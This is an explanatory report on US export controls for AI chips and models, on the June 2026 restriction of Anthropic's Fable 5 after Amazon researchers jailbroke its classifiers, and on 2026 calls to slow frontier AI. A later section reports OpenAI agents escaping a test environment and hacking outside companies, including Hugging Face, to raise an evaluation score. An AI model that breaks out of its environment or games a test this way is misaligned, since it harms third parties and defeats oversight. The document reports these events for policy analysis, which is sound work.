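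In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, well below the new limit on TPP, so the United States would now consider allowing sales to China of chips more powerful than those it first barred in 2022.

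The rule capped exports of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. It also required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment and the exporter to certify that no American order would be delayed. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company could apply for H200s in Shanghai on easier terms than in Singapore.

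The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Officials approved 879,868 advanced AI chips for export between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee and reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The records do not show how many reached China. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s there.

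Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (December 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the MATCH Act would restrict more chipmaking tools.

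### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country, sending its data and instructions over a network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. This has no parallel with missiles, because a buyer must take delivery of a missile to use it.

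BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. Under its new rule, suppliers of advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world need a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. The requirement also applies when an operator starts renting existing chips to such companies. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, so Chinese shopping and video apps can keep serving foreign users.

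The different limits are easier to compare as numbers of H100s.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips one buyer could get each year without a licence under the diffusion rule | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Most powerful single chip eligible for case-by-case review for China, January 2026 | just under 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Computing power a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence, November 2026 | 12 million | about 760 |

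At the rate that Scher and colleagues assumed for sixteen H100s, 760 H100s would need about ten months to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. The threshold is therefore far too low for a company trying to train a frontier model in 2026.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. It formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

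The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule. BIS has also claimed that its 2023 rules already barred some of these rentals, which surprised companies that had built data centres to offer them.

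### The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan

The United States depends on the Netherlands and Japan for controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, since 2019. In 2023 it also restricted the best machines of the previous generation, which use deep-ultraviolet light, and Japan introduced its own controls. BIS added more equipment to its list in October 2023, apparently to catch up with the Dutch and Japanese controls.

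The United States has also pressed allies to restrict exports by threatening to apply its own controls to their products. In December 2024 it extended its controls to more foreign-made tools but exempted countries whose controls matched its own. Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions and were expected to announce related controls in return, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The MATCH Act would similarly give allies eight months to restrict most of the remaining deep-ultraviolet machines before American controls applied. The Netherlands and the European Commission oppose it. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the Dutch would bear much of the cost.

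Taiwan matters because TSMC could make AI chips for anyone who sent it a design. American rules in effect require the Taiwanese company to check its customers for the US government. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres and need a licence, unless it can show otherwise or the designer has approved status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Taiwanese designers can qualify as "authorized" under the November 2026 rule but Israeli ones cannot.

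No multilateral agreement sets common rules for selling AI chips to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to produce them, because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The European Union cannot easily fill the gap, because all 27 member states would have to agree to give the Commission authority over such exports, as CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* explains.

Governments agree even less on software. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI finds that they differ on when existing controls apply to algorithms, training data and models. Catch-all controls cover these if the buyer wants them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but governments have not agreed which other military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify refusing a sale.

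### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Epoch AI compares its own with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | Equivalent of 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Equivalent of 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

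Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips would amount to about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Its range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The allegations in indictments and press investigations add up to nearly 300,000 H100s, though courts have not yet tested most of these allegations and some of the chips may not have arrived. Customs records also suggest a large trade, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

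If the central estimate is right, many chips were smuggled despite the controls, but the controls still had a large effect. The smuggled chips amount to only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the American company xAI had.

China's own production has not made up the difference. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips with deep-ultraviolet machines, which are slow and wasteful for circuits this small, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks SMIC can't make them any smaller with its current tools. Huawei's largest known AI data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

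Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to drop from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei could raise its output by half over two years and still fall that far behind if Nvidia grows as fast as the world market. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year, or more than sixfold in two years. The forecast could be too low if China's ChangXin Memory learns to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

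### How far behind Chinese models are

China has about a seventh of the computing power of the United States, but its models are only months behind. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that models with published weights, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware suggests the overall gap could grow to nine months. It reports that the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on one widely used index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

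These figures measure different things. The gap in cybersecurity can be wider than the gap in general ability, and a model can trail by many points but only a few months if the leaders have just improved quickly. None of the estimates covers unreleased models or measures how many customers a developer can serve. In July 2025 Moonshot released a model that topped global rankings of open models, then had to acknowledge complaints that it was extremely slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

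The gap is small partly because Chinese developers have not relied only on chips in China. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers. Some Chinese companies have also trained their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, which chip controls do not address. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3.

The November 2026 rule will be a clearer test of how much chips matter. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. The company has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is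 looking for capacity in Europe. Its rival Zhipu, also called Z.AI, has also fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. If both companies' next models are late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the chip rule caused.

### Whether controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead of even a few years is valuable when AI is improving quickly. The evidence that the controls delay China is fairly strong. China has the engineers, the electricity and the government support to build AI data centres, yet Huawei makes a small fraction of Nvidia's output. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. The Dutch ban seems to have done the most to limit Chinese production. CSIS judges that it should in principle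 prevent China from making the two most advanced generations of chips.

Critics reply that every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from each other. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's spending on chipmaking tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to run their models on its chips. Lost sales could also weaken Western toolmakers, which use revenue from China to fund the research that keeps them ahead.

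The rise in Chinese toolmakers' share is weaker evidence than it looks that American controls drove China toward self-sufficiency, because China was already pursuing it. In 2014, eight years before the main American controls, China adopted a national plan to lead the world at every stage of chipmaking by 2030. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China then grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, so open trade was also helping China build its industry. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chips, which is hard to explain if American controls were the main reason for its pursuit of self-sufficiency.

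The controls probably did change the behaviour of private companies. DeepSeek bought Nvidia chips while it could, and few developers would have put up with unreliable Chinese software if they had a choice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the gap with American models would widen in the near term, but that China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

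People in this dispute also confuse selling chips to China with selling it the machines that make them. Selling China chips takes customers away from Huawei, while selling it chipmaking machines helps Huawei's suppliers produce more. Someone who wants to keep China dependent on American technology could therefore consistently favour selling chips and withholding machines. The United States has sometimes done the reverse, tightening limits on chips while leaving many older machines on sale. Chinese companies accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, and they have more than doubled their stock of deep-ultraviolet machines since the end of 2023.

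### How chips compare with missiles

Chip supply is much more concentrated than missile supply was. About a dozen countries had Scuds when the MTCR began, and some, such as North Korea, could copy and sell them. Only a Dutch company sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. A few governments can therefore impose a control on chips that would have required dozens of governments for missiles.

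Foreign availability is also lower. Saudi Arabia could buy missiles from China, but China has no comparable alternative to Nvidia and has had to smuggle chips, rent them or make its own. Other countries could find an alternative before China does. A government that the United States refuses might accept slower Huawei chips, although Huawei can hardly meet Chinese demand at present.

The MTCR's partners gave up some sales of rockets and drones, but the civilian market for chips is far larger, which makes restraint more expensive. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region that includes China in the three months to October 2026, even after it stopped selling the H200. The deep-ultraviolet machines that make Huawei's processors also make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics. China produces about two-thirds of the world's supply of one of the most common types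 of these chips, so a broad ban on the machines could raise prices for buyers everywhere and cause a shortage of cars, a risk the MTCR's partners did not face.

China is also much better able than Argentina or North Korea to retaliate and to build an industry of its own. In autumn 2025 it announced worldwide controls on rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. The United States then agreed to suspend for one year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them. The rule had been in force since late September. In exchange, China suspended its new controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025).

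A country building its own chip industry faces a difficulty that missile builders did not. A copy of a 1950s Scud can still hit a city, whereas a copy of an old AI chip is worth less each year as competitors buy better ones. This helps the controls if their aim is to keep the United States ahead. It helps less if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed to achieve it.

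## The June 2026 US export restriction on Anthropic's models

Controls on AI chips do little to stop people abroad from using a model that runs in an American data centre. On 12 June 2026 the US government tried for the first time to restrict models themselves. It ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence, and Anthropic shut both down for everybody. The government withdrew the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on whether a company exports anything when someone abroad uses its model.

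### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, which could use it to defend computer systems against attack. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

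On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

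The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of it. Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. The requirement covered allied governments, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans' access to both models too. Its older models stayed available.

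### The reasons and the retreat

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Like the missile regime's catch-all control, this power can cover goods that are not on any control list. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

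The letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials and their allies gave reporters several explanations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a different worry. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

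Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed very little. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what an ordinary defender would ask.

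The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak exposed, though much of it comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. The evidence does not show that Fable was safe from a worse jailbreak. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

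The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

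An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no court has tested the legal theory behind the order, and the government can use it again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they release models without first consulting the government.

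### What counts as an export

Export law was written for goods that leave the country. To apply it to an AI model, a government has to decide whether it is controlling the model's weights, its answers or its use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) draws this distinction.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. A company that sends the weights abroad has exported them. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable online never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and hardly any of its customers.

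A model's answer can be an export if it contains controlled information. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The user then has the controlled information without obtaining the model's weights. This theory supports filtering dangerous answers better than it supports banning foreigners, most of whom want help with something else. Lutnick's order also named the models rather than any type of answer.

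The order depended mainly on the weakest of the three claims, that using a model is an export. That claim conflicts with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, as does the November 2026 rule on rented chips. The House had also passed the remote-access bill in January 2026, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover such use.

The government's best reply is that a rival can copy a model by using it enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that American rules do not treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that customers run as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison with ordinary software is convincing as a reading of the rules but less convincing as policy, because copying a model through its answers seems practical enough that developers work hard to prevent it.

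Export controls are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Export rules usually control information only if it is needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter named no such item. Brockmann at SIPRI finds the same problem in the multilateral rules. A basic machine-learning algorithm has too many uses to count as "required" for any one weapon, whereas a model trained on data labelled for a military purpose might qualify. The most capable models are general-purpose, so this test may miss the models that worry governments most.

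### Weights, answers and distillation

An AI capability can cross a border in three ways, and the supplier keeps a different amount of control in each.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the supplier can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The model itself | Nothing, if the recipient has enough chips to run it |
| Use over a network | Answers | Block the account, add safeguards or withdraw the model |
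| Distillation | A new model trained on the answers | Prevent further copying, but not recall the new model |

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model learns to imitate the strong one on the kinds of questions the developer asked but may be worse at everything else, and the developer still needs chips to train and run it. Distillation is hard to block because the individual questions can be harmless. A classifier built to detect hacking will not flag someone collecting a million answers about mathematics, so the supplier has to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

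Publishing a model's weights openly sets a firmer limit on control. Anthropic could take Fable away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening because they were all using copies on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Published weights are an ordinary file, and every download is a complete copy that works without contacting the developer and can be copied again. People who have the old version can keep using it even if the developer deletes the original or releases a safer one. They can also leave out any separate classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

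Export law tightens this limit because it generally exempts software and information that are already public. The Biden administration's short-lived control on model weights, for example, covered only unpublished ones. A company may therefore need a licence to send its weights to a foreign laboratory, but not to sell the same laboratory a model whose weights anybody can download. Export rules are least likely to cover the public release of weights, which governments can never reverse.

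Anthropic's tests weakened the case for restricting Fable because other models matched it. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which is known for publishing its weights. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked Lutnick, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether unrestricted models could do the same things. Restricting an American model can limit access only to abilities that open models lack, and by recent estimates open models catch up within months.

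### How the missile regime controls knowledge

The Missile Technology Control Regime has faced a version of this problem since at least 2003, when its partners agreed to bring "intangible" transfers, such as emails and conversations, under their national export laws. The regime's list covers each item and the technology behind it, including technical data, such as drawings, formulae and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Software has its own controls. A partner that approves the sale of a machine also approves the minimum information needed to install and repair it.

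*Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (Héau and Brockmann, 2024), a SIPRI study, found that these rules are hard to enforce. Customs officers cannot inspect an email, so governments depend on intelligence, audits and companies that report themselves. The researchers gathered 22 cases, and most of the prosecutions they could find involved American companies or prosecutors, partly because many other partners have no deemed-export rule. Even among the partners, few governments have much experience of detecting and prosecuting such transfers.

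A company can easily break export rules without meaning to arm anyone. Between 2012 and 2019, employees of 3D Systems, an American 3D-printing company that made spacecraft parts and military electronics, allegedly emailed controlled design files to a subsidiary in China to get price quotes, and the email system backed them up to a server in Germany. Investigators learned of possible problems from a customer's disclosure and a federal agent's visit. The company accepted penalties of up to $27 million for 151 alleged violations. Nobody knows how many similar transfers go unnoticed, so known cases are not enough to judge how well the controls work.

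The regime has two exemptions that protect ordinary science. Basic scientific research is exempt if its main purpose is to discover fundamental principles rather than to achieve a practical aim. Information in the public domain is exempt if people may pass it on freely. Universities struggle with both exemptions. For example, an early-stage project may look like basic research but can count as applied research if a company funds it with a product in mind.

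Norwegian courts disagreed about how to separate basic research from military research. In January 2015 Norway expelled Hamid Reza Karimi, a professor at the University of Agder, and his Chinese doctoral student Hu Xiaoxiang, over research on controlling hypersonic aircraft. A district court overturned the expulsions that September, calling the work basic research. An appeal court then ruled against Karimi, holding that the work had a specific military application and that doctoral research draws on expertise beyond what is public. The court objected to the collaboration rather than to the published articles. It later emerged that Hu had been affiliated with a Chinese military missile research centre.

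That ruling makes sense for missiles because engineers learn much of the skill of building them by working alongside experts, not from published papers. A government that restricts training can therefore slow a programme even when the theory is public. The same is true of the people who train frontier models. The argument applies much less to a finished model's weights, because they are already the product, whereas an engineer with a rocket drawing still has to build the rocket.

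### Checking who uses a model

If a supplier keeps its weights private, a government can still ask it to check its customers. Lutnick's list of 26 June did this in the simplest way, by naming the institutions that could use Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies a similar idea to hardware. Suppliers of advanced chips must ask whether a foreign data centre has Chinese customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre that rents out thousands of chips probably has few enough large customers to investigate each one, but a chatbot has millions of users, many of whom never log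 in to it directly. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that businesses build models into their own tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use a restricted model without knowing it.

Buyers can also evade customer checks by using intermediaries. In one of SIPRI's missile cases, Jonathan Soong, an American administrator, sold flight-modelling software to a Chinese university on a US blacklist by putting the sale through another company in Beijing. Soong knew who the real buyer was and went to prison for 20 months, but an AI company might not know who its real customer is. Checks should still make large-scale distillation harder, because a rival would need many convincing false customers, but they are unlikely to stop a foreign agency that needs only a few accounts.

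Nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous. Anthropic already barred access from within China, so the non-Americans who lost access on 12 June were mostly in other countries or already in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, yet the order treated Britain the same as China. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that allied governments have learned that Washington can cut off their access to American AI without consulting them. The missile regime's partners, by contrast, agree on a published list of controlled items, and each decides how to apply it.

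The order could also have harmed research. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign employees might exclude the people best able to fix the flaw that worried the government, and over time would make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would go home. The ban lasted less than three weeks, so nobody has been able to measure either effect.

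The trade objection is partly that the policy is inconsistent. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britons from American models. Investors and customers also had to consider that the government could shut down a product overnight by private letter. Others had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had advertised Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants Congress to set the standards and procedure by law.

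A published threshold would address many of these complaints. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical abilities that trigger a control, as it does for chips. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily an attacker could use them and how easy they are to find. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure, since other public models could already do the same things. Such a scale would also focus attention on what a model lets people do, which its developer can test before release, rather than on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check for hundreds of millions of people.

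## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Four weeks after the US government withdrew its order against Anthropic's models, employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to help create ways to slow AI development. By December, the heads of several of those companies had also called for some kind of slowdown. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to one.

The ozone negotiators had an alarming measurement, a leading producer that came to support limits, substitutes that chemists could plausibly develop, and an American government that expected to benefit even if it acted alone. Events in the second half of 2026 offer some evidence on whether similar incentives exist for limiting AI.

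### From a letter to draft legislation

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed, and a few days later Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324.

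Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to start slowing frontier AI immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

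The basic argument for slowing down is that safety research takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that this remains true even if AI systems do most of the research. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

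On 30 November Amodei outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, submit to independent tests and meet safety thresholds before going further, and the government could block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it was used to speed up development of the next. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a law against superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

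A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from predicting its own internal code. The Montreal Protocol's limits, by contrast, are set in tonnes, a unit that is the same in every country. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce its limits.

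### The response in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That seems to exclude control by an international body, but not all regulation. Frudd (2026) quotes him in *Bessent* as open to "reasonable" regulation that would not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

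The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the White House now calls "super intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, although the accord states that it may make sense to write the steps into law later.

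China's state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

The two governments nevertheless established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits at a September summit in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, for example, the channel could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the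 channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who sits at each end.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next exchange, in Shenzhen in November, to cover methods of testing models before release. The main result he announced afterwards was that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

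Like the Vienna Convention, the dialogue has so far set no limits, but the Convention was a written treaty and the dialogue has not produced one. The Convention led to the Montreal Protocol in thirty months, so a modest start does not rule out a stronger agreement. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

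### Whether the Hugging Face attack was AI's ozone hole

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

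The attack changed minds in the industry, much as the ozone hole had alarmed governments. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training. The employees' letter came a week after the disclosure. Amodei cited the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for slowing down. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

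As evidence, though, the attack was almost the reverse of the ozone hole. In 2026 everyone knew whose agents were responsible but the damage was minimal, whereas in 1985 scientists had measured severe damage without establishing its cause. A government has to accept a forecast about future models to treat the attack as a warning of catastrophe, and a sceptic can instead blame one company's poor security. Amodei answers that similar but milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

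Estimates of the danger also vary widely, even among people who have worked at the same company. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low" in August. In September one of its researchers resigned because he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The two estimates cover different periods and need not conflict, but a finance ministry could do little with them in a cost-benefit table like the one American officials had for ozone.

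American voters are less divided. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Two-thirds think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent think too slowly. The larger obstacle is the president's veto. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats will have 56 and at least 250 in the new Congress, so they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to forty in the House. By comparison, nearly the whole Senate supported strict limits on CFCs.

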